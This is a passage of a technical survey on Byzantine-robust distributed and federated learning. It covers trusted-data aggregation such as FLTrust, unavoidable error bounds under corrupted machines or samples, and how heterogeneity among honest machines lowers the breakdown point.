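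In the ten-machine example, suppose individual data points are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A verified point is closer to the wrong mean only if it lies more than 2.5 standard deviations from the true mean in the direction of the wrong one, which happens 0.6% of the time. The chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially as the server adds verified points, so choosing among $L$ candidates takes only about $\ln L$ of them. Charikar and colleagues prove that one verified point is enough when the loss depends on a single weighted sum of the features, because the untrusted data have already confined the answer to a small ellipse.

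The conversion also works in reverse. If a method needs $k$ verified points, a server that has none can draw groups of $k$ points from the untrusted data, run the method on each group, and return the list of answers. After about $(1/(1-\alpha))^k$ draws, at least one group probably contains only honest points.

The amount of trusted data this saves depends on the required accuracy. Chen, Compton and colleagues need on the order of $\ln L/\varepsilon^2$ verified points for an error of $\varepsilon$, whereas estimating the mean from verified data alone takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$. With 75% corruption, 1,000 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that is about 31 points instead of 4,000, ignoring constants. But $\ln L$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it would be about 19,000. This exceeds the dimension, so the server would do better to ignore the untrusted data.

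The server can also apply the idea in every round of training. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) describes a server that stores a clean dataset and uses semi-verified mean estimation as its aggregation rule. Because the server chooses one gradient per round, the number of candidates does not grow from round to round.

### Scoring replies against a clean dataset

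Practical federated methods use trusted data more simply. In FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, introduced, the server collects about 100 clean examples, called the root dataset, and computes its own update $g_0$ from them in each round. It gives the reply $g_i$ a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between the two, or zero if they point in opposing directions:

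$$s_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i.$$

The second formula rescales every reply to the length of $g_0$ and takes an average weighted by the scores.

Cao and colleagues prove an error bound that holds for any number of malicious machines. After many rounds, the bound is of order $\sqrt{d/n_0}$, where $n_0$ is the number of examples in the root dataset. Adding honest machines or giving them more data does not shrink this limit, so the guarantee is of the same order as one for training on the root dataset alone.

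In one dimension, a reply with the same sign as $g_0$ becomes exactly $g_0$ after rescaling, and any other reply gets a score of zero. The server therefore follows its own 100 examples, and the machines contribute nothing. In many dimensions, honest replies can supply directions that 100 examples do not determine, but attackers can also push the step in those directions. If 90% of the replies are malicious and have a cosine of 0.1 with $g_0$, while the honest 10% have a cosine of 0.5, the malicious replies carry 64% of the total weight. The combined step still lowers the loss on the root data if it is short enough, because every reply with a positive score points partly in the direction of $g_0$.

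In experiments, the machines helped much more than the theorem guarantees. On handwritten digits, a model that Cao and colleagues trained on the root dataset alone misclassified 21% of test images. FLTrust misclassified 5% without an attack and at most 6% when 20 of 100 machines attacked. With up to 90% of machines malicious, its accuracy stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attack. On some of the other datasets, an attack designed against FLTrust lowered the share of malicious machines it could tolerate to about 40% or 60%. *ByGARS* (2020) tested a related method, which scores workers with an auxiliary dataset, against seven attackers with only one honest worker.

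### When the trusted data are unrepresentative

All of these methods replace the assumption of an honest majority with the assumption that the trusted data resemble everyone else's. This second assumption can be hard to satisfy. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which had employees type on its keyboard to create a clean dataset, but employees may not write like the public. In one dimension, if the trusted data's mean is off by $b$, FLTrust's answer is also off by $b$, even if every machine is honest.

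Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, include this mismatch in their guarantee. Let $F_0$ be the loss on the trusted data and $F_H$ the average loss of the honest machines, and suppose that at every $w$

$$\|\nabla F_0(w) - \nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \le \eta_0 + \eta_1\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2, \qquad \eta_1 < 1.$$

Their method works with as few as one honest machine, though the number of rounds in the bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-\alpha)$. If the machines send uncompressed gradients, the bound on the average squared gradient of $F_H$ includes a term

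$$\frac{2\eta_0}{1-\eta_1}$$

that neither more rounds nor smaller steps remove.

Shestakov and colleagues also tested which kinds of mismatch do harm. They trained a ten-category image classifier while 60% of the machines sent gradients from mislabelled data. With 1,500 representative trusted images, the best accuracy was 84.0%, against 60.9% from training on those images alone. Turning the trusted images grey hardly mattered. When the trusted images covered only five of the ten categories, accuracy peaked at 82.8% but fell to 63.6% by the end of training. With two categories, it never exceeded 16%.

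A skewed root dataset can also appear adequate until somebody attacks. When 80% of Cao and colleagues' root examples showed the same digit, FLTrust misclassified only 11% of images without an attack. The attack designed against FLTrust raised the error rate to 90%, no better than guessing.

*FoggyTrust* (2026) notes that FLTrust may also reject updates from honest machines with unusual data, merely because those updates differ from the one computed on the root dataset, much as the median can ignore a large honest minority. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) objects that a score of zero discards useful gradients. Its method also relies on a root dataset, but outperformed FLTrust even when its root dataset lacked three categories and FLTrust's was unbiased.

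A different remedy is to check each machine's updates against examples of its own data. According to *FedGuard* (2025), the DiverseFL method does this by having every client upload a few representative examples to a protected area of the server before training. This accommodates honest clients with unusual data, but a client that is already compromised at that point can upload false examples.

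## The error that corruption leaves below one half

Four bad machines out of ten can make a true mean of 0 indistinguishable from a mean very close to 0, but not from a mean of 5. Honest replies scatter around the true mean, so the clusters for two nearby means overlap, and a few false replies are enough to hide the difference.

In 2018 Yin and colleagues worked out how much error this causes when all honest machines draw from one distribution. For normally distributed data, they proved that every method has a constant probability of an error of at least order

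$$\frac{\alpha\sigma}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

The term $\sigma/\sqrt{nm}$ is the ordinary sampling error, which even the average of $nm$ honest data points would have. The term $\alpha\sigma/\sqrt n$ is the corruption error, which comes from corrupted machines and does not shrink as more machines join at the same corrupted fraction. It is the product of α and $\sigma/\sqrt n$, the typical error of one honest machine's average, which limits how far a false reply can be from the truth before it stands out.

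### Two means that look the same

Write $s = \sigma/\sqrt n$, so that an honest reply follows a normal curve with standard deviation $s$. In world A the true mean is 0 and the curve is $\varphi_A$. In world B the true mean is $\delta$ and the curve is $\varphi_B$. The adversary wants the replies to look alike in both worlds, so in each world it sends false replies wherever the other world's curve is higher. All replies together then follow

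$$(1-\alpha)\max(\varphi_A, \varphi_B)$$

in both worlds, and no method can tell them apart.

The number of false replies this takes depends on the total variation distance $V$, which is the area by which one curve rises above the other. The area under the higher of the two curves is $1 + V$, and the replies must add up to 100%, so

$$(1-\alpha)(1+V) = 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad V = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

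For two normal curves a distance $\delta$ apart, $V = 2\Phi(\delta/2s) - 1$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$ standard deviations. When $\delta$ is small this is close to $\delta/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$. Solving for $\delta$ at small α gives about $2.5\,\alpha s$. A server that gives the same answer in both worlds is off by at least half of that in one of them:

$$\frac{\delta}{2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\frac{\alpha\sigma}{\sqrt n} \approx 1.25\,\frac{\alpha\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

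Yin and colleagues use a simpler inequality for the distance between normal curves, which gives a constant of 1 instead of 1.25.

The false replies need not be extreme. At $\alpha = 0.1$ they are about $1.4s$ from the true mean on average, and about one honest reply in six is further away than that. For larger $\alpha$ the approximation underestimates the error, and the exact formula gives the following limits.

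| Corrupted fraction α | Unavoidable error, in units of $\sigma/\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 |

At 40% corruption, the unavoidable error is about as large as the typical error of a single honest machine, so one honest machine alone would do about as well. As the corrupted fraction α approaches one half, the error grows without limit, which is consistent with the breakdown point.

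With many machines and normally distributed replies, the median reaches this limit exactly, provided the adversary picked its machines in advance. The worst the adversary can do is send huge values. The half of all replies below the median are then all honest, and they make up a share $1/(2(1-\alpha))$ of the honest replies. At $\alpha = 0.1$ that share is 55.6%, which puts the median 0.14 standard deviations above the true mean. A trimmed mean that discards 10% of replies at each end has a worst-case bias of 0.21 standard deviations under the same attack.

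### More machines or more data

Take $\sigma = 1$, 10,000 data points on each machine and 10% corruption. With 100 machines, the sampling error and the corruption error in the bound of Yin and colleagues are both 0.001. With 10,000 machines, the sampling error falls to 0.0001, but the corruption error is still 0.001. Using 100 times as many machines therefore reduces the total only from 0.002 to 0.0011, while putting four times as much data on each of the original 100 machines would reduce it to 0.001.

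The corruption error exceeds the sampling error when $\alpha > 1/\sqrt m$, or equivalently $f > \sqrt m$. Up to ten bad machines in 100, or 100 in 10,000, therefore leave the order of the error unchanged. Cooperation still reduces error well beyond that point. One honest machine working alone would have an error of about 0.01, ten times the corruption error at $\alpha = 0.1$.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error with momentum shrinks towards zero as training goes on, which seems to put it below the limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, attribute the difference to the momentum result's assumption that gradients in different rounds are independent. This is roughly true if machines collect fresh data for every round, and $n$ then effectively grows with the number of rounds. A hospital that trains on the same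 10,000 records throughout gets no such benefit, because averaging over rounds removes the noise from drawing small batches but not the peculiarities of its records.

### Corrupted machines and corrupted samples

So far α has been a share of machines. The adversary could instead change, say, 10% of all samples, wherever they are stored. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) uses a model of this kind, in which the adversary sees every clean sample, knows the estimator and can change any set of fewer than half the samples.

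The derivation above still applies, but with $n = 1$, because each sample now acts as its own machine. A false sample can go undetected within the scatter of single samples, which is $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The unavoidable error is therefore of order $\alpha\sigma = 0.1$, which is $\sqrt n = 100$ times larger than before. This factor grows with the amount of data on each machine.

With 10,000 machines, the adversary could alter 1,000 of the 10,000 samples on each machine. The altered values lie about 1.4 from the true mean on average, where many genuine values also lie. Each machine's average moves by 0.14, or 14 times the typical scatter of honest replies. The server would immediately detect a shift that large in a single machine's average, but here all the averages shift together and form a tight cluster around the wrong value.

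An error of 0.14 is also the best achievable, and reaching it requires each machine to compute a robust estimate, such as the median of its samples. If the machines take plain averages, the adversary can set every reply to any value by altering one sample per machine. Only one sample in 10,000 is then false, but every machine is corrupted, so no aggregation rule on the server can recover an accurate estimate.

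An adversary with a fixed number of false samples therefore does more damage by spreading them out. Ten million false samples concentrated on 1,000 of the 10,000 machines cause an error of order 0.001. Only 100,000 false samples cause an error of the same order when they are spread over all the machines.

A statement such as "the method tolerates 10% corruption" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the 10% refers to machines or samples. Counting machines suits hijacked phones, because the attacker controls some phones completely and the others not at all. If four hospitals use the same faulty labelling software, every hospital's data contains errors, and only a count of samples describes them. A guarantee for samples also covers machines if they all hold the same number of samples, since 10% of the machines then hold 10% of the samples, but it gives up the factor of $\sqrt n$.

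The best unit for counting corruption can also be part of a machine's reply. *Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models under partial corruptions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that describe a population as a mixture of several groups. Each machine sends an estimate for every group. Suppose there are three groups, and 99 of 100 machines each send one false estimate, with the errors spread evenly over the groups. Then 99% of the machines are corrupted, but only 33% of the estimates for each group are false.

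Using them is harder than taking a median in each coordinate, because the machines may list the groups in different orders. Zhang and colleagues try each machine's reply as a template and match every other estimate to the nearest group in it. They keep the template around which the majority of estimates cluster most tightly, and discard estimates far from the cluster. The method needs at least one machine whose reply is entirely sound, but doesn't require identifying that machine. If the groups are distinct enough and few false estimates land near the true ones, the error is of order $1/\sqrt{nm}$, the same as if the false estimates had been known and removed.

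### Learning frequencies from untrusted sources

The same gap between samples and machines appears when the data are words or categories instead of numbers. The task is to estimate how often each of $K$ possible values occurs, such as each word that phone users might type next. The usual measure of error is the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute errors in all $K$ frequencies.

Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, give a two-line proof of a lower bound on the error from corrupted samples. Suppose each sample takes one of two values. In one case, the first value always occurs, and the adversary replaces a share α of the samples with the second value. In the other, the second value truly occurs with frequency α, and the adversary does nothing. An estimator cannot distinguish the two cases from the samples, but the true frequencies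 differ by $2\alpha$ in $L_1$ distance, so its error is at least α in one of them. At 10% corruption, this lower bound is 0.1, however many samples there are.

For corrupted sources with $n$ samples each, Qiao and Valiant prove a much lower limit. No method can achieve an error below

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2n}}$$

with probability above one half, even with infinitely many sources. (In their own notation this is $\epsilon/\sqrt{2k}$.) With 10% corruption and 10,000 samples per source it is about 0.0007.

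The $\sqrt n$ can be explained with two coins that have nearly the same chance of heads. A single toss hardly distinguishes them. The number of heads in 10,000 tosses distinguishes them about 80 times better, measured by total variation distance, and this advantage grows as $\sqrt n$, where n is the number of tosses. An adversary who controls a share α of the sources can hide only a difference of order α between the distributions of whole batches, which corresponds to a difference of order $\alpha/\sqrt n$ between the coins.

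Qiao and Valiant also found a method that matches their limit up to a constant, but its running time grows exponentially with $K$ and the proof covers only α below 1/900. Two years later Jain and Orlitsky removed both restrictions. For a given set of values, their algorithm computes the share of each source's samples that falls in the set and compares it with the median share over all sources. It scores the sources that deviate from the median by more than chance would explain, then deletes sources at random with probability proportional to their scores. Each deleted source is corrupted with probability at least 95%. Checking all $2^K$ sets of values would take too long, so the algorithm solves an easier optimisation problem to find a set with high scores.

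For α up to 0.4 and enough sources, they prove an error of at most

$$100\,\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

The logarithmic factor increases the bound only slightly, but the constant is large. At 10% corruption and 10,000 samples per source, the bound is 0.15, more than 200 times Qiao and Valiant's limit. The constant probably comes more from the proof than from the algorithm, since in simulations with up to 49% corruption the algorithm was nearly as accurate as one given the list of corrupted sources.

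*Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) reached a similar accuracy with a different method. Its error is of order $\alpha^{1-1/t}\sqrt{t/n}$ for any whole number $t \ge 4$. Raising $t$ brings the power of α closer to 1, but $t^2$ appears in the exponent of the running time. A few months later, *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2020) combined the two approaches. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs fewer samples when the frequencies follow a known kind of pattern, such as a steady decline from one value to the next.

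### How close the simple rules come

For training by gradient descent, the early robust methods missed the limit by different amounts. Chen, Su and Xu divide the machines into slightly more than $2f$ groups, average the replies within each group, and take the geometric median of the group averages. The $f$ bad machines can spoil at most $f$ groups, so most groups stay clean. But each group has only about $1/(2\alpha)$ machines, and its average has a typical error of

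$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n/(2\alpha)}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{n}}.$$

The corruption error is therefore of order $\sqrt\alpha/\sqrt n$ instead of $\alpha/\sqrt n$. At 10% corruption and 10,000 points per machine, that is 0.003 compared with 0.001. Chen, Su and Xu suspected that a finer analysis might remove some of this extra error. But with so few groups, an adversary can corrupt nearly half of the values that enter the median by placing one bad machine in each of $f$ groups, and the table above shows how much this increases the error.

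The coordinate-wise median of the individual replies avoids this problem. Its error is of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{1}{n},$$

where the last term comes from skewed data. It exceeds the corruption error only if $\alpha < 1/\sqrt n$, which means below 1% for 10,000 points per machine.

The trimmed mean has no skewness term and matches the lower bound in its dependence on α, $n$ and $m$, provided the server trims a share $\beta$ that is at least α and not much larger. The proof is short. Let $t$ be the error of the honest machines' average and $u$ the largest error of any single honest machine. Trimming removes at most $2\beta m$ honest replies, each off by at most $u$. At most $\alpha m$ bad replies survive, and because $\beta \ge \alpha$ they lie within the range of the honest ones, so they too are off by at most $u$. Together this gives

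$$\text{error} \le \frac{t + 3\beta u}{1 - 2\beta}.$$

For normal data, $t$ is of order $\sigma/\sqrt{nm}$, while $u$ is $\sigma/\sqrt n$ times a factor that grows very slowly with $m$. With 10,000 machines, that factor is about four, and the bound for $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.015, although the actual worst-case bias calculated earlier is 0.002.

Gradient descent needs many rounds of communication. Yin and colleagues prove the same order of error for a median of estimates that the machines send in a single round, but only when the loss is quadratic. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reduces communication for a wider class of convex problems. In each round, one machine solves an optimisation problem on its own data and corrects it with the median or trimmed mean of all the machines' gradients. The corruption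 error stays at order $\alpha/\sqrt n$, but this machine must be honest.

### What the rules assume about honest data

The trimmed-mean proof depends on $u$ being small, so Yin and colleagues assume that gradients are sub-exponential, which means that extreme values become exponentially rare. Chen, Su and Xu make a similar assumption. The median needs less, namely a bounded variance and a bounded absolute skewness in each coordinate, the latter defined as

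$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|X-\mu|^3}{\sigma^3}.$$

The absolute skewness of a normal distribution is about 1.6. The theorem also requires each machine to have enough data for the skewness to average out, and its constants can make this requirement severe. For a simple linear regression, Yin and colleagues prove that the skewness is at most 480, and at that value the theorem requires more than 200,000 points per machine. A direct calculation for the same regression gives a skewness below 2.3, which makes the requirement trivial.

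If we assume only that the honest data have bounded variance, the limit itself is worse. Zhu and colleagues prove that the corruption error is then at least of order $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. Suppose each data point is 1,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise. The variance is about 1 and the mean is 0.001. With 10,000 points per machine, about 1% of the machines hold one of the rare values and reply 0.1, and nearly all the others reply 0.

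A server that must allow for 1% corruption cannot tell whether those replies are genuine or the true mean is 0 and the replies are false. Its error is at least 0.0005 in one of the two cases, about four times the limit for normal data at the same α. The absolute skewness of these data is about 1,000. The square root that worsened Chen, Su and Xu's result by a factor of three under strong assumptions is therefore unavoidable under weak assumptions.

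### Many dimensions

A coordinate-wise rule lets the adversary add a small bias to every coordinate at once, and a bias of $b$ in each of $d$ coordinates puts the whole vector off by $b\sqrt d$. With 10,000 machines holding 10,000 points each, 10% corruption, and a normal distribution with variance 1 in each of 10,000 coordinates, the median can be off by 0.0014 in every coordinate. The total error is then 0.14, which is 14 times the sampling error of $\sqrt{d/(nm)} = 0.01$. The lower bound of Yin and colleagues includes $\sqrt{d/(nm)}$, but its corruption term does not grow with $d$. They left open how to close this gap.

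Later methods close it by looking at all coordinates together. Suppose a share α of the replies lies a distance $a$ from the rest in some direction. They move the average by $b = \alpha a$, and they raise the variance of the replies in that direction by about

$$\alpha a^2 = \frac{b^2}{\alpha}.$$

Bad replies that cause a large bias therefore also raise the variance in some direction, even if they look ordinary in each coordinate. The filtering algorithm finds the direction in which the replies vary most. If the variance there is no larger than honest replies could produce, it returns the average. Otherwise it lowers the weight of each reply in proportion to its squared distance from the average in that direction, and starts again. Once the variance is down to order $\sigma^2/n$, the remaining bias is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/n}$, whatever the dimension. In the example that is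 about 0.003, ignoring constants.

Su and Xu (2018), in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, built such a filter into gradient descent and proved an error of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{nm}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{nm}}.$$

If the number of bad machines is at most on the order of the number of parameters, corruption does not change the order of the error. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) obtains the same accuracy in estimating gradients when up to a quarter of the machines are corrupted.

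The table compares the guarantees for data whose variance is about 1 in every direction. It omits constants and logarithmic factors. The filtering figures come from Zhu and colleagues.

| Rule | Error | Assumption on gradients | Breakdown point | Server's work per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median of group averages | $\sqrt{\alpha d/n} + \sqrt{d/(nm)}$ | Sub-exponential | 1/2 | $md$ |
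| Coordinate-wise median | $\alpha\sqrt{d/n} + d/\sqrt{nm} + \sqrt d/n$ | Bounded variance and skewness | 1/2 | $md$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\alpha d/\sqrt n + d/\sqrt{nm}$ | Sub-exponential | 1/2 | $md$ |
| Filtering | $\sqrt{\alpha/n} + d/\sqrt{nm}$ | Bounded variance | 1/2 | $\alpha m^2 d^3$ |
| Filtering of group averages | $\sqrt{\alpha/n} + \sqrt{d/(nm)}$ | Bounded variance | Unknown | $\alpha m^2 d^3$ |

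Some of the factors of $d$ arise because the proofs must bound the error at every possible parameter value at once. The theorem for the median also requires many more machines than parameters. With 1,000 parameters, 10% corruption and 10,000 points per machine, the condition requires well over 100,000 machines if the constants inside its logarithm equal one.

Filtering is more accurate but takes more computing time. With 100 machines, 1,000 parameters and 10% corruption, $md$ is 100,000 operations and $\alpha m^2 d^3$ is a trillion. Zhu and colleagues point to faster versions that take order $md$ operations, but to save time in their own experiments they instead split the model into pieces of 1,000 parameters and filtered each piece separately. The errors of the pieces add up in the same way as those of coordinates, so a model of 100,000 parameters would have ten times the error of a single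 piece. With a coordinate-wise rule, the same model would have 316 times the error of a single coordinate.

In those experiments from 2022, 20 of 100 machines attacked the training of small image classifiers. Filtering and a closely related method withstood every attack, while each of the older rules failed against at least one. Filtering group averages has a better guarantee than plain filtering but performed worse in these experiments. Zhu and colleagues left open whether one method can combine the best possible error, efficient computation and a breakdown point of one half. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) still cites Yin and colleagues for the statistical limit and Zhu and colleagues for the effect of dimension.

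### Bad replies that do not hide

All these limits assume an adversary that places its replies where they do the most harm. *Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models* (2024) proves a bound that depends on where the bad replies actually fall. Its method finds the tightest cluster that contains half of the replies and discards everything far outside it. If $r$ is a small multiple of $1/\sqrt n$, the error is of order

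$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + r \cdot \frac{\text{number of bad replies within } r \text{ of the truth}}{m}.$$

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 machines are bad, each machine holds 10,000 points, and $r = 0.02$. If all the bad replies lie within 0.02 of the truth, the last term is 0.002, which is again of order $\alpha/\sqrt n$. If they instead fall at random, each might have a chance of about $r^3$, or eight in a million, of landing that close. The expected number of bad replies near the truth is then 0.008, and the corruption error practically vanishes although $\alpha$ is still 10%. A broken chip that returns unrelated numbers would behave like this, but one that adds a small error to a correct gradient would not. The method is the same for both kinds of fault, so it can be used without knowing in advance which one is present.

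## How differences among honest machines lower the limit

The error bounds for a corrupted minority mostly assumed that all honest machines draw their data from one distribution. Honest replies then differ only through sampling noise, which shrinks as each machine collects more data. But replies from hospitals with different kinds of patients will still differ however many records the hospitals collect, so false replies can continue to pass for honest ones. This heterogeneity can also push the breakdown point well below one half.

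### Truthful replies that look false

Most robust rules give less weight to replies that lie far from the others, and an honest machine with unusual data sends such replies in every round. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured this effect using real medical records. Four honest hospitals trained a classifier for heart disease, and the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients, sent the most distant replies. The robust rules gave it only 49% to 66% of an equal share of the influence.

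An adversary can exploit such differences just by copying honest replies. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) introduced the "mimic" attack, in which all corrupted machines copy one honest machine's reply. Suppose four of seven honest machines reply 0 and three reply 1, so that the honest average is 0.43. If three corrupted machines copy a 1, the median of all ten replies is 1, and if they copy a 0, it is 0. In experiments, the attack harmed robust rules only when the honest machines held different data. A theorem about such cases must include a measure of how much the honest gradients differ.

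### Two constants for disagreement

Recall that $F_i$ is the average loss on machine $i$'s data and $F_H$ the average loss of the honest machines $H$. The honest machines satisfy **(G, B)-gradient dissimilarity** if, for every parameter $w$,

$$\frac{1}{m-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2.$$

The left side is the variance of the honest gradients. At the best parameter, $\nabla F_H$ is zero, so $G$ limits how much the honest gradients differ there. $B$ limits how fast these differences may grow as the parameter moves away from that point.

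Much of the earlier theory set $B=0$, which requires one limit on the variance for all values of $w$. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues show that this fails even for two honest machines doing least-squares regression. Each machine holds one data point with an input $x$ and an output $y$, and its loss is $(wx-y)^2/2$. The first machine has $x=1$ and $y=0$, so its gradient is $w$. The second has $x=0$ and $y=1$, so its gradient is always 0. Their average gradient is $w/2$, and the variance is

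$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(w-\frac{w}{2}\right)^2+\left(0-\frac{w}{2}\right)^2\right]=\frac{w^2}{4}.$$

This grows without limit as $w$ does, so no constant $G$ is large enough. But the squared average gradient is also $w^2/4$, so the condition holds with $G=0$ and $B=1$.

For convex losses, the curvature gives usable values of both constants. If no honest loss curves more sharply than $L_{\max}$, and $F_H$ curves at least as sharply as $\lambda$, Allouah and colleagues prove that the condition holds with

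$$G^2=\frac{2}{m-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla F_i(w^*)\|^2, \qquad B^2=\frac{2L_{\max}}{\lambda}-1,$$

where $w^*$ now minimises $F_H$. If $L_{\max}$ is ten times $\lambda$, this gives $B^2=19$, which can be far too pessimistic. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, prove that $B^2=2\Delta^2/\lambda^2$ also works with the same $G$, where $\Delta$ is the largest difference in curvature between two honest machines. In linear regression the curvature depends only on the inputs. Hospitals with similar patients but different ways of recording outcomes would therefore have a small $B$, and their disagreement would appear in $G$.

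### The lower breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error on every problem with given constants $G>0$ and $B$ only if

$$\frac{f}{m}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

Even then, on some of these problems the loss $F_H$ at the algorithm's output exceeds its minimum by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\lambda}\cdot\frac{f}{m-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2.$$

The paper writes $\mu$ for the curvature $\lambda$. When $B=0$, the limit is the usual one half. The bounds below are for 100 machines, ten of which are corrupted.

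| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Factor multiplying $G^2/(8\lambda)$ when $m=100$, $f=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 8 | 1/10 | no finite bound |

Adding machines while keeping the corrupted fraction the same doesn't change the factor. More data on each machine helps only to the extent that $G$ comes from sampling noise. If the hospitals' patients really differ, $G$ levels off at a positive value, and the error does too.

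### Two scenarios with quadratic losses

The proof adapts the argument for the one-half limit, in which two different truths produce the same replies. Take a single parameter $w$ and three groups of machines:

- $f$ "z machines" with loss $\frac{a}{2}(w-z)^2$, whose data favour the value $z$;
- $f$ "zero machines" with loss $\frac{a}{2}w^2$, whose data favour 0;
- $m-2f$ "middle machines" with loss $\frac{b}{2}w^2$, which also favour 0 but may do so more weakly.

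In one scenario the zero machines are corrupted, and in the other the z machines are. The corrupted machines only have to follow the protocol on invented data, so the server receives identical replies in both scenarios.

If the z machines are corrupted, the best parameter is 0. If the zero machines are corrupted, it is

$$u=\frac{fa}{(m-2f)b+fa}\,z.$$

Any answer is at least $u/2$ away from one of these two values. The honest loss has the same curvature $c$ in both scenarios, so the excess loss in one of them is at least $cu^2/8$. This bound grows with $u$, so it is strongest at the largest $u$ for which the honest machines still satisfy the dissimilarity condition.

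When $B=0$, the curvatures must all be equal, since otherwise the differences between the gradients would grow without limit as $w$ grows. With $a=b=\lambda$, the variance of the honest gradients is $\lambda^2z^2f(m-2f)/(m-f)^2$ when the $z$ machines are honest. Setting this equal to $G^2$ gives the largest permitted $z$, and the excess loss is then $fG^2/(8\lambda(m-2f))$, which is the theorem's bound for $B=0$.

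A positive $B$ allows the middle machines to be flatter than the rest. The calculation is simplest if they are completely flat, with $b=0$, although the published proof keeps a slight curvature and lets it shrink. Flat machines send a gradient of zero whatever $w$ is. Only a share $p=f/(m-f)$ of the honest machines then has any preference, and all of those send the same gradient $g$. The average honest gradient is $pg$ and the variance is $p(1-p)g^2$, so

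$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{squared average}}=\frac{1-p}{p}=\frac{m-2f}{f}.$$

If $B^2\ge(m-2f)/f$, or equivalently $f/m\ge1/(2+B^2)$, the condition holds for every $z$. In the adversary's scenario, $z$ can then be arbitrarily far away, so the error has no limit.

Suppose four hospitals want to estimate the effect of a drug. Two are honest but never prescribe it. Of the two that do, one is honest and the other is corrupted. Although three quarters of the hospitals are honest, the server has only two conflicting reports about the drug and cannot tell which to trust. Here $B^2=2$ and the limit is 1/4, which the single corrupted hospital reaches. More generally, if only a share $p$ of the honest machines holds relevant data and those machines agree, the formula reduces to the condition that there must be fewer corrupted machines than honest machines with relevant data. The second machine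 in the least-squares example also had no relevant data, because its input was 0.

When $f/m$ is below the limit, the middle machines need some curvature for the condition to hold. Allouah and colleagues choose $a=\lambda(1+B^2)$ and $b=\lambda\left(1-\frac{f}{m-2f}B^2\right)$, which gives the bound in the theorem. As $f/m$ approaches the limit, $b$ falls to zero and the bound goes to infinity.

### How close an algorithm can come

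Recall that the squared error of an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest replies. Under gradient dissimilarity, the squared error of the server's gradient is therefore at most

$$\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2.$$

With a suitable step size, a round of gradient descent lowers the loss whenever this error is smaller than the squared gradient itself. If $\kappa B^2<1$, training makes progress until $\|\nabla F_H\|^2$ is about

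$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

With the smallest possible coefficient, $\kappa=f/(m-2f)$, the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ becomes $f/m<1/(2+B^2)$ and the remaining squared gradient becomes $fG^2/(m-(2+B^2)f)$. Both match the impossibility result, apart from a factor of four in the error. Ruan and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a general $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule cannot avoid an error of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, with or without momentum, so a better guarantee requires a smaller $\kappa$.

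Several well-known rules have a $\kappa$ far above the minimum when few machines are corrupted. With one corrupted machine in 100, the minimum is about 0.01, but Krum's coefficient is at least 0.98, according to a lower bound by Bareilles and colleagues. Krum returns a single machine's reply, so it does not account for the differences among the other 99.

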